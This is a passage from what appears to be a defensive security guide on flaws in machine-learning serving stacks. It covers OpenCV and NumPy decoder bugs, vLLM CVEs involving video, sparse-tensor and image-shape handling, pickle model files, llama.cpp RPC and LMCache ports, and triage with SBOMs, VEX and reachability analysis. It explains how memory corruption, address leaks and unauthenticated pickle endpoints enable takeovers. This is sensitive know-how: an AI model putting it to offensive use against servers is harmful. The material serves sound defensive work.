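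Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. None of the 15 was in the frameworks' own code. Thirteen were in code that opens images (11 in OpenCV, one in OpenEXR and one in libjasper), and the other two were in NumPy and the sound reader wave.py. The researchers listed 12 as a crash or denial of service, two as heap overflows (a type of out-of-bounds write) and one as an integer overflow.

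A flaw listed here as a crash may be able to do worse. CVE-2017-12601, in OpenCV's reader for BMP images, is listed as a crash, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-12601* (2017) describes it as a buffer overflow that might let an attacker run code, and gives it a severity score of 8.8. The 15 flaws are also not a random sample, because the researchers mostly tested the programs by fuzzing (running them on very many generated inputs), which finds crashes and hangs more easily than wrong answers.

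### How an empty array hung a sound classifier

The flaw in NumPy's `pad` function, CVE-2017-12852, does not corrupt memory. The function lengthens an array by adding elements at both ends. In "reflect" mode, it takes the new elements from a mirror image of the array, so padding [1, 2, 3] by two on each side gives [3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1].

An array of *n* elements can supply only *n* − 1 mirrored elements at a time, because the element at the edge acts as the mirror. Larger amounts of padding take several passes. NumPy stored the number of elements it could safely add in a variable called `safe_pad`, and repeated the following steps for as long as the remaining padding was larger than `safe_pad`. This version is simplified to equal padding on both sides:

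```python
safe_pad = length - 1
while remaining > safe_pad:
    step = min(safe_pad, safe_pad * (remaining // safe_pad))
    remaining -= step
    safe_pad += 2 * step
```

With three elements and a padding of 4, `safe_pad` starts at 2. The first pass adds two elements to each side, which leaves 2 to add per side and raises `safe_pad` to 6. Since 2 is not larger than 6, the loop ends, and a final line adds the remaining two elements to each side.

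With an empty array, `safe_pad` starts at 0 − 1 = −1. The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so 4 // −1 is −4, and multiplying by −1 gives 4. The smaller of −1 and 4 is −1, so the step is −1. Subtracting −1 from the remaining padding raises it from 4 to 5, while `safe_pad` falls to −3. The following passes continue the same way:

| | Remaining padding | `safe_pad` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | −1 |
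| After pass 1 | 5 | −3 |
| After pass 2 | 8 | −9 |
| After pass 3 | 17 | −27 |

Each pass triples `safe_pad`, which stays negative, and increases the remaining padding, so the remaining padding is always larger than `safe_pad` and the loop never ends. The original code, still available in Debian's *arraypad.py*, has a separate branch for one-element arrays but none for empty arrays.

Xiao and colleagues showed that a specially made sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow application that classifies city sounds. The application passed an empty array to `pad`, and the process ran until someone stopped it. A recording with no samples could easily produce an empty array, so a user could plausibly cause the same hang by accident.

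Shcherbina's *BUG* (2017), the patch that fixed the flaw, adds two lines before the loop:

```python
if narray.size == 0:
    raise ValueError("There aren't any elements to reflect in `array`")
```

The padding of 4 in the example above comes from the test in this patch. The patch's check was slightly too strict, because NumPy can pad some empty arrays without reflecting anything, such as when it widens a table with zero rows from three columns to five. A later version of the fix, in openSUSE's *CVE-2017-12852-pad-empty-array-infinite-loop.patch*, raises the error only if the function has to pad along an axis of length zero.

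Debian's *CVE-2017-12852* rates the flaw's security impact as negligible. That is reasonable for a scientist's own script, where the author can press Ctrl-C and fix the data. But in a service that passes sound files from the public to the same function, the loop lets one user occupy a processor core indefinitely.

### The missing size check in OpenCV's BMP reader

BMP files usually store the bottom row of the picture first, so OpenCV starts writing at the last row of the memory it has reserved. It finds that row by multiplying the height minus one by the number of bytes in a row. For 200 rows of 600 bytes, it moves forward 199 × 600 = 119,400 bytes. The height comes from the file, and before the fix OpenCV didn't check it against any limit. An unsuitable height could put the starting point outside the reserved memory, and the pixel values would then overwrite other memory.

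The fix, which Xiao and colleagues reproduce, checks that the width and height are both positive and below a maximum. It then multiplies them as 64-bit numbers, so the product can't overflow, and compares the result with a maximum number of pixels. OpenCV runs this check in the function that opens all image files, so it also protects the code that reads other formats.

The researchers point out that an attacker could use such a flaw to change a classification, either by overwriting the results in memory or by taking control of the program and skipping part of the model's calculation. They don't report an experiment in which a label changed. Changing one deliberately would take some care, because the program decodes a picture before the model classifies it. The scores for the attacker's picture don't exist yet, and the model would write over anything placed where they will go. The stray pixels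 would have to overwrite data already in use, such as another user's scores, the list of species names or the model's weights.

The researchers did demonstrate a takeover through another missing check in the same reader. A BMP file can include a palette, which is a numbered list of colours. OpenCV reserved memory for 256 colours at four bytes each, or 1,024 bytes, but it read the number of colours from the file without checking that it was at most 256. A palette of 300 colours needs 1,200 bytes, so the last 176 would be written past the end of that memory. With a malformed BMP image, the researchers opened a remote shell through Caffe's sample image classifier. The classifier's own code contained no mistake and only called OpenCV to open the image.

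### Cameras and microphones

Some systems, such as a wildlife camera that classifies pictures from its own sensor, accept no files. Xiao and colleagues consider the risk of malformed input lower in such a system because the owner controls the hardware that produces the pictures. They say some risk remains because an attacker may tamper with the sensor. If the camera sends its pictures to a server for classification, an attacker may also work out how the two communicate and send other data directly to the server.

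The second case is common because many phone apps only let people take a new photograph. The server can't distinguish a photograph sent by the app from one sent by a program that imitates it. The endpoint that receives the photographs therefore belongs on the map like any other upload endpoint, even if the app never lets people choose a file.

### CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM

In February 2026, the vLLM project disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a video. NVD lists versions 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected. The CVSS score is 9.8, close to the maximum. The attack combined weaknesses in several projects:

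| Step | Component | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow fails to open an invalid image and reports an error | Pillow | The error text contains a memory address | None needed in Pillow |
| The server returns the error to the user | vLLM | It forwards the text unchanged | vLLM removes addresses from error messages |
| The server downloads a video and passes it to OpenCV | OpenCV's Python package | It bundles an FFmpeg with a known flaw | vLLM requires a newer OpenCV package |
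| FFmpeg decodes JPEG 2000 data in the video | FFmpeg | It writes past the end of its reserved memory | A corrected decoder |

Pillow behaved normally. When Python prints an object that has no custom description, it includes the object's memory address, which is useful to a developer working on their own machine. The fault was in vLLM, which sent this text to untrusted users.

The address matters because an attacker normally has to guess where things are in memory. According to NVD, the leak reduced the guesses needed from 4 billion to about 8. A wrong guess normally crashes the process. If the server takes a minute to restart, 8 guesses would take 8 minutes. Four billion would take more than 7,000 years, so without the leak the FFmpeg flaw would mostly have been a way to crash the server.

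That flaw, CVE-2025-9951, is in the code that reads the description of a JPEG 2000 picture's colour channels. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the vLLM vulnerability depends on it, and that the server retrieves and processes the attacker's video automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default vLLM installation requires no login. Setting an API key, a password that programs send with each request, didn't prevent the attack either, because the invocations endpoint processed the request before checking the key.

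GitLab also notes that servers without a video model are not affected. They have the same packages, and most scanners would give them the same severity score of 9.8, but requests to them can't reach FFmpeg. An operator with a map of which code decodes each type of media could have worked out in minutes whether a server was affected.

### Why the package list did not show it

vLLM's list of requirements included opencv-python-headless, the version of OpenCV for servers without a screen. `pip list` printed that name but not the FFmpeg bundled inside, just as it prints Pillow but not libwebp.

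MITRE's FFmpeg record, *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), appeared on 9 September 2025, and the vLLM record followed 146 days later, on 2 February 2026. Between those dates, the FFmpeg flaw was public but no record connected it with vLLM. Operators could have made the connection if their inventory listed the bundled FFmpeg and their map showed that user-supplied links reached it.

Early assessments of the FFmpeg flaw also gave little reason to hurry. Debian rated it a minor issue in *CVE-2025-9951* and postponed the repair in three releases until the FFmpeg project fixed the corresponding older versions. Debian was assessing a general media library, which many people use to play files they chose themselves. The vLLM rating is for a server that decodes files from anyone and has a leak that makes the flaw much easier to exploit.

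### What the fix changed

According to *CVE-2026-22778*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, vLLM has removed memory addresses from every error message before sending it since version 0.14.1, which also requires a newer OpenCV package with a patched FFmpeg. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so upgrading was the main remedy for anyone serving a video model.

The second change is hard to confirm from version numbers. According to the bug report, opencv-python 4.13.0.92, released the day after the vLLM disclosure, contained the outdated FFmpeg 5.1.6. MITRE lists all FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected, and Debian marks even its own 5.1.7 as vulnerable, but OpenCV's maintainers may have backported the repair. Anyone who serves video should therefore check whether the FFmpeg in the installed package contains the repair. If they can't tell, they can replace the package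 with one that has a newer FFmpeg or none. The first change doesn't depend on OpenCV, and it removes the leak that made a takeover practical.

*Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* (rdwj, 2026) points out that most people who run vLLM use it only for text but still install OpenCV, and proposes installing it only for users who ask for video support. Deleting OpenCV from vLLM's requirements isn't enough, because vLLM also requires mistral_common, which itself requires OpenCV. The proposal adds that OpenCV 4.13 contains an old copy of the cryptography library OpenSSL, which crashes at startup on machines set up to follow the US government's FIPS rules for cryptography. Operators of those machines had to choose between a version of OpenCV with a critical flaw and one that wouldn't start.

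vLLM's video decoder changed repeatedly in the same period. By April 2026, vLLM had made PyAV its default, but the developers then stopped installing PyAV automatically because of its licence, so servers needed OpenCV again. By version 0.25.1, vLLM could also use TorchCodec, which relies on the operating system's FFmpeg instead of bundling one. The release notes for that version describe a bug that stopped the server from starting if the system had no FFmpeg, even if the server never used TorchCodec. Each of these changes could mean that a different copy of FFmpeg decoded the video from the same link, so the team has to check that row of the map again whenever it upgrades vLLM.

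## Tracing tensors, output schemas and model files to the code that reads them

Suppose the bird service adds an assistant, a language model running on vLLM that answers questions about birds. Most requests to it contain only text. But the same server may also accept other kinds of data, and some of its programs read model files and messages from other machines, which never pass through a public endpoint. The map of inputs needs a row for each:

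| Input | Who can send it | Code that reads it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor in a request | Any user, in some configurations | PyTorch's loader, then vLLM | Memory corruption, exhausted memory, engine crash |
| Schema or pattern for the answer | Anyone whose request fields reach the inference server | A compiler such as XGrammar or Outlines | Hang, exhausted memory, crash |
| Model file | Whoever published the model | PyTorch's loader or a GGUF loader | Takeover, crash, useless answers |
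| Message from another server | Any machine that can reach the port | llama.cpp's RPC server, LMCache | Takeover, crash |

### Tensors in place of text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then looks up each token in a table to get a row of numbers called an embedding. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how a program can skip both steps and send embeddings directly, including ones that match no token in the model's vocabulary. The program saves the embeddings as a tensor in a PyTorch file, encodes the file as text and puts it in the request, so the server opens a PyTorch file from whoever sent the request.

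Prompt embedding files are large. If a model uses 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, a ten-token question takes 81,920 bytes, compared with a few dozen as text. In *[BugFix] Add support for loading prompt embeds tensors serialized on unavailable devices*, from August 2025, vLLM contributor qthequartermasterman (2025) suggested sparse tensors as one way to reduce the size. At the time, vLLM could load sparse tensors but never expanded them, so its engine failed later.

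A sparse tensor is a list of positions and values, together with a declared shape. Every position that isn't on the list holds zero. PyTorch's *torch.sparse_coo_tensor* has an example with two rows, four columns and three values: 3 at row 0, column 2; 4 at row 1, column 0; and 5 at row 1, column 2. Expanding it gives the full grid:

```
0 0 3 0
4 0 5 0
```

Memory holds the rows one after the other, in eight slots numbered 0 to 7. The value at row *r* and column *c* belongs in slot 4*r* + *c*, so the 3 goes into slot 2, the 4 into slot 4 and the 5 into slot 6.

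Suppose the list gives the position of the 4 as row 3, column 1, although the declared shape has only rows 0 and 1. The formula gives slot 13, which doesn't exist. At four bytes per number, the grid takes up 32 bytes, but the program writes the 4 at byte 52, in memory that belongs to something else. A negative row number makes the program write before the start of the grid. A column number that is slightly too large can cause an error that is harder to notice. For example, row 0, column 5 gives slot 5, which is inside the grid but in the wrong row, so the program carries on with a wrong number.

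Checking each position against the declared shape prevents all of this. Without that check, the sender chooses both where in memory the program writes and what it writes, whereas the overlong row of pixels in the first section could only overwrite whatever was next to it.

### Three repairs for one missing check

vLLM accepted the contributor's change on 16 August 2025, and version 0.10.2 was the first release with the flaw that became CVE-2025-62164. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), the new code loaded the user's file, confirmed that it held a tensor of one of three number types and expanded it. Nothing compared the positions with the shape. PyTorch can make that comparison, but it leaves the check off unless the calling program turns it on.

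The contributor had planned a test that generated many random tensors and checked that each was unchanged after loading. Such a test covers only valid tensors, because a malformed one has no correct expanded form to compare with. The random generator also interfered with the project's GPU tests, so the contributor dropped it and called the remaining test "weaker than I'd like".

vLLM disclosed the flaw in November 2025 with a CVSS score of 8.8, and warned of crashes and possibly takeover. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the route to the flaw as unauthenticated, although Red Hat's own score assumes that the attacker has basic access. Both descriptions fit some servers, because vLLM's login is optional.

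The first repair, version 0.11.1, switched prompt embeddings off by default, which protected everyone who didn't use them. vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026), published in January, acknowledges that the flaw remained for everyone else. Version 0.13.0 then turned on PyTorch's check. The advisory lists versions before 0.11.1 as affected but 0.13.0 as the repaired version, so a scanner that used the first number would have passed version 0.12 as safe. The correct range appears in the record for CVE-2026-56340, which NVD received from the security company VulnCheck in June, more than five months after the advisory.

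Even then the check could fail, because PyTorch's switch applies to the whole process. vLLM's code noted the current setting, turned the check on, loaded the tensor and put the old setting back. One chat request can carry several tensors, and vLLM loaded them at the same time:

| Step | First tensor | Second tensor | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code notes "off" and turns the check on | | On |
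| 2 | | Code notes "on" and turns the check on | On |
| 3 | Loading ends, and code restores "off" | | Off |
| 4 | | PyTorch loads a malformed tensor | Off |

This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which task finishes first. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) lists it as affecting versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to but not including 0.26.0. GitHub scored it 6.3 and rated the loss of availability as limited, although the malformed tensor reaches the same expansion step as in the original flaw. The attack depends on timing, but the attacker can keep trying. vLLM now puts a lock around the check so that only one tensor is checked at a time. An operator who offers prompt embeddings needs version 0.26.0 or later to get all three fixes.

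### Which version of PyTorch turned the check off

vLLM's advisories disagree about PyTorch. The one from November 2025 blames a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, while the one from January 2026 says that PyTorch has left the check off since about version 2.0. An operator could read the first as saying that any server with PyTorch 2.7 is safe.

PyTorch's documents suggest that each advisory describes a different check. When a program builds a sparse tensor from a list of positions, a general setting controls whether PyTorch checks them. The documentation for version 2.1 listed this setting as off by default, and PyTorch's *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* page still does. Loading a saved tensor from a file is a separate operation, and the release notes for version 2.8.0 say that PyTorch now skips validation "when loading sparse Tensors from external storage". So it seems that PyTorch checked sparse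 tensors loaded from files, whatever the general setting was, until version 2.8.0 removed that check.

The release notes list that change under "Performance", so a team that reads only the security items and incompatible changes before upgrading would have missed it. Newer versions of PyTorch also leave the check off by default, so any program that loads sparse tensors from untrusted sources has to turn it on itself. The team can search the server's code for `torch.load`, as it did for image packages, and trace how the code uses the result.

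### Valid tensors that fill the memory

A sparse tensor can pass the check and still stop the server. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a 2.6-kilobyte file that declares a shape of 30,000 by 30,000. The tensor is valid because every position it lists lies inside that shape, but expanding it at four bytes per number takes 3.6 billion bytes, more than a million times the size of the file. A tensor with a single value in a grid of 2²⁰ by 2²⁰ is also valid and would need 4.4 trillion bytes.

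A limit on request size doesn't help against this, because the 10 MB maximum in NVIDIA's guide to prompt embeddings is thousands of times larger than the file in the example. vLLM instead multiplies out the declared shape before it reserves any memory, and rejects the tensor if the result exceeds the operator's limit, set in `VLLM_MAX_EMBED_DECODE_BYTES`. Setting the limit to zero turns the protection off, which is easy to do by mistake because zero looks like the strictest value.

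### Embeddings and pictures of the wrong shape

CVE-2025-62372, the vLLM flaw from the discussion of CVSS scores, involves image embeddings, which are ordinary tensors with no positions to check. vLLM checked how many dimensions a tensor had but not their lengths, so it accepted a 10 by 4,095 tensor for a model that expects 4,096 numbers per row.

With a model that supports such input, the engine crashed when it tried to copy the embeddings into the model's input, as GCVE's *GHSA-PMQF-X6X8-P7QW* (2025) explains. With other models, it crashed slightly earlier, when a check inside the engine found that the input was invalid, according to OSV (2026). Because that check ran inside the engine, its failure stopped the engine for everyone. Checks on a request belong in the code that receives it, which can reject one user's request and keep running.

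Operators who couldn't upgrade could restrict the server to trusted users with an API key, or set the number of images and other media allowed per request to zero. According to the advisory, the second option defeats the purpose of a model that accepts images. vLLM's manual still warns that prompt embeddings with the wrong shape may crash the engine, and tells operators to enable these embeddings only for trusted users.

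An ordinary picture can cause a similar failure. NVD's *CVE-2026-22773 Detail* reports that a picture of one pixel by one pixel stopped the whole vLLM server when it was running a model based on Idefics3, a family of models that read images. The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0.

The cause was a guess about the order of the image's dimensions. Some programs store a picture as height, width and colour, and others put colour first. The guess is easy for a 480 × 640 × 3 picture, because only the 3 is a plausible number of colour channels. A single colour pixel, with shape 1 × 1 × 3, is ambiguous because greyscale pictures have one channel, so the first 1 could also be the number of channels. Corgea's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* reports that the image processor wrongly assumed colour came first. The shapes then failed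 to match later in the code, causing an error that nothing caught.

This error was an ordinary exception that Python can catch, and it did not corrupt memory. The file was also valid. Web pages often contain invisible one-pixel images that advertisers use to count visitors, so a program that forwards every picture on a page to the model could have crashed the server by accident.

A missing shape can also cause a wrong answer without a crash. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010788* (2026) describes how vLLM computed a picture's hash, a short fingerprint, from its pixels but not its width and height. A picture of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could therefore get the same fingerprint if their pixels came in the same order. Servers use fingerprints to recognise pictures they have already processed, so the model could receive stored results for someone else's picture. The bulletin classes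 the flaw as a possible leak of sensitive information.

### Schemas and patterns for the answer

Someone who calls the bird assistant from a program may want the answer in a fixed form, such as a JSON object with a species and a count. Many inference servers let the caller send a JSON schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, or a regular expression, a pattern the output must match. The server passes either one to a library such as XGrammar or Outlines.

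The library compiles the schema into rules that determine which tokens may come next. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it scores every token in its vocabulary. The server excludes the tokens that the rules don't allow, then picks from the rest. If the schema allows only "heron", "wren" and "kingfisher", and the model has written "king", the only tokens left are those that continue the word to "kingfisher", such as "fish" or "fisher".

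A schema is therefore a small program that an untrusted user writes and the server compiles, and even a short one can require a lot of work. For example, a pattern might accept any string of the letters a and b whose twenty-first letter from the end is an a. Checking the string from left to right requires keeping track of the last 21 letters, because the string could end at any point. Those letters have 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations. A compiler that creates a separate state for each combination builds a table of millions of entries from one short line. Another compiler may avoid the table by following many possibilities at once, but it then does more work for every token.

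Nested repetition multiplies in the same way. If a pattern has three nested groups, each allowed to repeat up to 100 times, a compiler that writes out every copy produces a million copies of the innermost group.

Nesting uses up a different kind of memory, the stack, which has a fixed maximum size. A schema can legitimately refer to itself. For example, a comment on a bird photograph may have replies, which are comments with replies of their own. Compilers usually handle each level by having a function call itself, and every call takes up some of the stack. Python stops at a set depth and raises an exception. Compiled C++ code, including the core of XGrammar, normally has no such limit unless its programmers add one, and a process that runs out of stack space crashes.

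Servers also cache compiled schemas to avoid compiling the same one twice. A sender who changes one field name in each request adds a new entry every time, so the cache grows until it reaches a limit or fills the memory or disk.

A recent case is in llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ engine for running language models on one's own machines. In *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, Faisal (2026) reports on CVE-2026-137057, a flaw in how the engine's server, llama-server, handles grammars, which are rules that constrain a model's output. Anyone who could reach the server could hang it and exhaust its memory. Build b7118 introduced the flaw, which lasted until b12604, released on 21 November 2026.

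Whether users of the bird service can send a schema depends on how the application builds its requests. If it copies only the user's text into its own request, the library compiles only schemas the team wrote. If it forwards the user's whole JSON object to vLLM, a user can add a schema field even though the application's pages don't offer one. The team can test this by sending the public endpoint a request with a small, harmless schema and checking whether the answer follows it.

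### Model files

Strangers can rarely send a model file to a running service unless the service hosts other people's models. The operator usually downloads the file, so the main risk is that an attacker published it or replaced it.

PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain calls to functions, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. A malicious model can therefore take over the machine without any flaw in the loader. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting prevents this by accepting only tensors and a short list of approved types. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that the setting would be on by default. Files that contain a whole model object, and not just its weights, then fail to load until someone passes `weights_only=False`. People who need an old model to work will be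 tempted to do that, so it is worth searching for:

```
grep -rn "weights_only=False" /path/to/server/code /path/to/site-packages
```

Each match should load only files that the team made itself or has good reason to trust. The setting doesn't protect against malformed tensors, and vLLM had it on throughout the sparse-tensor flaws.

Other formats contain no instructions but still depend on numbers in a header. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, begins with a description of the tensors in the file, including their shapes and where each one starts. A header might list a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, starting at byte 1,000, which should take up 33,554,432 bytes. If the file is only 20 million bytes long, as it could be after an interrupted download, a loader that doesn't check the tensor's size and position against the file's length will read more than 13 million bytes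 past the end.

Counts in a header can also cause overflows, as image sizes can. If a header gives a count of 2⁶¹ + 1 entries of eight bytes each, the total wraps round to 8 in a 64-bit number, and the loader reserves only eight bytes. The loader can catch this and many smaller false counts by comparing the count with the number of bytes left in the file. Every entry takes up at least one byte, so a count larger than that number must be wrong.

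Loaders don't always validate tensors, because doing so takes time. *CheckTensors*, a manual page from the file-processing library vendor Aspose, describes a setting that checks the shape and data of every tensor in a GGUF file. The setting is off by default, adds 10 to 30 seconds to the startup of a model with seven billion parameters, and is "not intended for production". Repeating the check at every start may be too slow for a server that restarts often. Because the file doesn't change between restarts, the team can run the full check once, when it accepts the file, and record a checksum. After that, it only has to confirm that the checksum still matches.

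Declared sizes also matter in PyTorch files, which are zip archives that record the unpacked size of each compressed part. PyTorch reserves that much memory as it loads the file. A few megabytes of compressed zeros can unpack to many gigabytes, and the resulting tensor may use only a small part of that data. vLLM is exposed to this problem because it accepts users' embeddings in this format. Its limit on declared shapes can't prevent the problem, because PyTorch unpacks the data before there is a tensor to measure. vLLM therefore adds up the declared sizes of all the parts before loading the file, and rejects the file if the total exceeds the same limit.

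Some files pass every such check but contain no trained model. PyTorch can save a file with empty space in place of the weights, for another program to fill in later. If that program stops halfway, the file still has the right layout and size, so the model loads but gives useless answers. The quickest way to detect this is to test a newly loaded model on a few inputs with known answers before it receives any requests.

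### Messages between machines

Large models often run on several machines, which send tensors and stored results to one another. Programmers tend to assume that every message on these channels comes from a trusted server, and many of the channels don't require authentication. The code that reads these messages parses input just as a public endpoint does, but it doesn't appear in a list of public endpoints.

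llama.cpp has an optional RPC server (for remote procedure call) that lets one machine pass part of a model's work to another. On 26 November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, an out-of-bounds write in this server with a CVSS score of 9.8. One of the operations a client can request copies data into a tensor. If the client named a destination tensor with zero elements, the server skipped its bounds check and went ahead with the copy, as Faisal explains. An empty tensor has no room for any data, so the right response was to refuse.

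Empty input also caused the endless loop in NumPy's `pad`, and in both cases the programmers had written code only for non-empty tensors. The consequences were much worse here. A client could also find out where the server kept its data in memory and so direct the copy to an address of its choice. A leaked address similarly made CVE-2026-22778, the video flaw in vLLM, more dangerous.

The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, but only on machines that run the RPC server. People who use llama.cpp on a single computer have probably never started it. The project had already called the component "fragile and insecure" and told people not to run it on an open network. Faisal cites an analysis that counts this as the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. By 27 November nobody had reported an attack. Build b12658, released two days before the disclosure, fixes the flaw.

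The second case is in LMCache, an add-on for inference servers that stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. In one mode, its worker processes share these results over a network port. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that the port required no login and that LMCache opened part of each message with pickle. Anyone who could connect could send a valid pickle with instructions in it, and LMCache would carry them out, so an attack needed no malformed data. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, also has a score of 9.8 and affects versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6.

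By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine. A deployment on several machines can't work that way, so operators often open the port, 5555 by default, to the network. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so the attacker's code would have had full permissions. Version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that holds only data. Until they can upgrade, operators should let only trusted hosts reach the port.

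An attacker on the internet normally can't connect to either port directly. But internal networks are often wider than their operators realise, and one compromised laptop or forgotten test server may be enough. The team can list the open ports on each machine, and inside each container, with this command:

```
ss -ltnp
```

For each port, it prints the address on which a program is listening and, with sufficient permissions, the program's name. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, or from the same container if the container has its own network. A program listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from any network the machine is on. If its port isn't a public endpoint, the port needs its own row on the map, with the program that reads the messages, the format it expects and the machines that can connect to it.

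## Deciding which known flaws need action first

With an inventory and a map of inputs, the team can run a vulnerability scanner. The scanner looks up each library and version from the SBOM in a database of known flaws and prints a finding for every match. A stack like the bird service's can produce hundreds of findings, far more than a small team can fix in a week.

Most of the known flaws that scanners report may not affect the project being scanned. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked by hand what two common scanners, Grype and Trivy, reported for 16 open-source projects in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. They confirmed only 9 of the 113 findings, so 92.0% were false alarms. The main cause was that the projects never used the flawed part of the library. Bad inventories weren't to blame, because the researchers made theirs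 from lock files, which record the exact version of every package. The sample is small, though, and the researchers searched each project's own source code, so they could have dismissed a flaw that the project reaches only through another library.

The team can sort its findings by asking five questions in this order:

1. Is the flawed version present?
2. Does anything in the service call the flawed function?
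3. Can input from outside reach that call?
4. What happens if the function fails?
5. Are attackers already using the flaw?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", the finding comes off the urgent list. The last two questions determine the order of the rest. It makes sense to check the library's version first, because finding out whether it contains a fix may take minutes, while working out what an attacker could do with a flaw can take days. The exception is when attackers are already using a flaw and the update is simple, because installing the update is then quicker than investigating.

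### Fixes that the version number doesn't show

Backported fixes, which leave a library's main version number unchanged, cause many false alarms. Debian 9, for example, kept OpenSSL at version 1.1.0l while eleven revisions of the Debian package fixed a total of 25 CVEs.

How often this happens depends on the library. Alexopoulos and colleagues took one CVE for each of ten native libraries that Python packages often bundle. They compared the number of packages that looked vulnerable from the version with the number that really lacked the fix. Five of the ten were:

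| Library | Packages that bundle it | Vulnerable by version number | Actually without the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCRE2 (text patterns) | 70 | 61 | 2 |
| curl (downloads) | 67 | 37 | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 241 | 179 | 102 |
| FFmpeg (video) | 53 | 18 | 17 |
| HDF5 (scientific data) | 61 | 47 | 47 |

Nearly all the PCRE2 copies came from Linux distributions, which had backported the fix. Package maintainers usually compile FFmpeg themselves, and Debian and Red Hat no longer officially support HDF5. A backported fix is therefore likely to explain a finding in PCRE2 but unlikely to explain one in a video decoder.

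If a copy of a library came from a distribution, the team can look up the CVE in the distribution's security tracker and compare the full package version, including the revision at the end. The distribution stops backporting fixes when it ends support. Many Python packages were still using a build image based on CentOS 7 when support for CentOS 7 ended in June 2024, and anything built on that image since then can contain unpatched libraries.

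Errors in vulnerability databases add more false alarms. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), notes that incomplete or late NVD entries make the problem worse. NIST's decision to analyse only priority records has probably added to it.

### VEX statements

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format for recording whether a flaw affects a product. The supplier publishes a machine-readable statement that lists the product, the CVE and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement usually gives a reason, for example that the build leaves out the flawed code or that the product never runs it. Scanners that support VEX can then hide findings marked "not affected".

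Zhou and colleagues object that VEX is only a way of communicating. It doesn't check whether a statement is true, and somebody at the supplier still has to do the analysis. A statement can also become false when someone else uses the product. The maker of a container image may correctly write that nothing in it runs the TIFF decoder, but the statement becomes false if another team adds an upload page to the image.

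The bird team can write VEX statements for its own service so that it doesn't have to investigate the same finding after every scan. It should keep the evidence with each statement and recheck the statement when it adds an endpoint or upgrades the library.

### How tools decide that a function is unreachable

A flaw is reachable in a deployment if input to that deployment can get to the flawed code. Most reachability tools check only whether any chain of calls leads from the program to the flawed function.

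A static analyser reads the code without running it and builds a call graph, a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function it may call. The analyser starts at the program's entry points, such as the functions that handle web requests, and follows the arrows. If it reaches the flawed function, it reports the chain of calls; otherwise, it reports the function as unreachable. The analyser must be told which function contains the flaw, and Zhou and colleagues note that the main databases often don't record this in a form that tools can read.

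Missing arrows are the main weakness. The bird service might choose how to open an upload like this:

```python
openers = {"photo": open_photo, "sound": open_sound}

def handle(kind, upload):
    return openers[kind](upload)
```

The last line calls one of two functions without naming either. If the analyser can't determine what the dictionary contains, it draws no arrow for that call, and everything that `open_sound` calls, down to the sound decoder, looks unreachable.

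In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested static reachability verdicts by running two small Python programs and recording which functions ran. The verdicts were based on call graphs from Joern, an open-source code analyser. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of the 123 ran. The project's test script alone ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked as unreachable ran.

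A few missing arrows caused many of the errors. Asciinema stores the class for each command and calls it later, much like the dictionary above. Restoring four missing calls, most of them in this mechanism, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The errors also affected security findings. A separate scan had reported six possible security problems in the two programs, and anyone relying on the call graph would have dismissed five of them, even though all five were in functions that ran.

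Those error rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose two programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with one that people had compiled by hand. They also review earlier measurements, which vary widely:

| What researchers analysed | What static analysis missed |
|---|---|
| 31 Java programs | 11.6% of the call graph recorded at run time (median) |
| 39 Python projects, with the tool PyCG | 51% of observed calls, mostly calls on built-in types |
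| JavaScript packages that use vulnerable libraries | 47.6% of the cases that a manual check found reachable |
| Android apps | 61% of the methods that ran |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show how languages compare. But all of them are high enough that an "unreachable" verdict alone should never close a finding. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changes doubtful verdicts to "unknown". It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five security findings. A "reachable" verdict is more useful, because it comes with a chain of calls that a person can check.

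### From Python into native code

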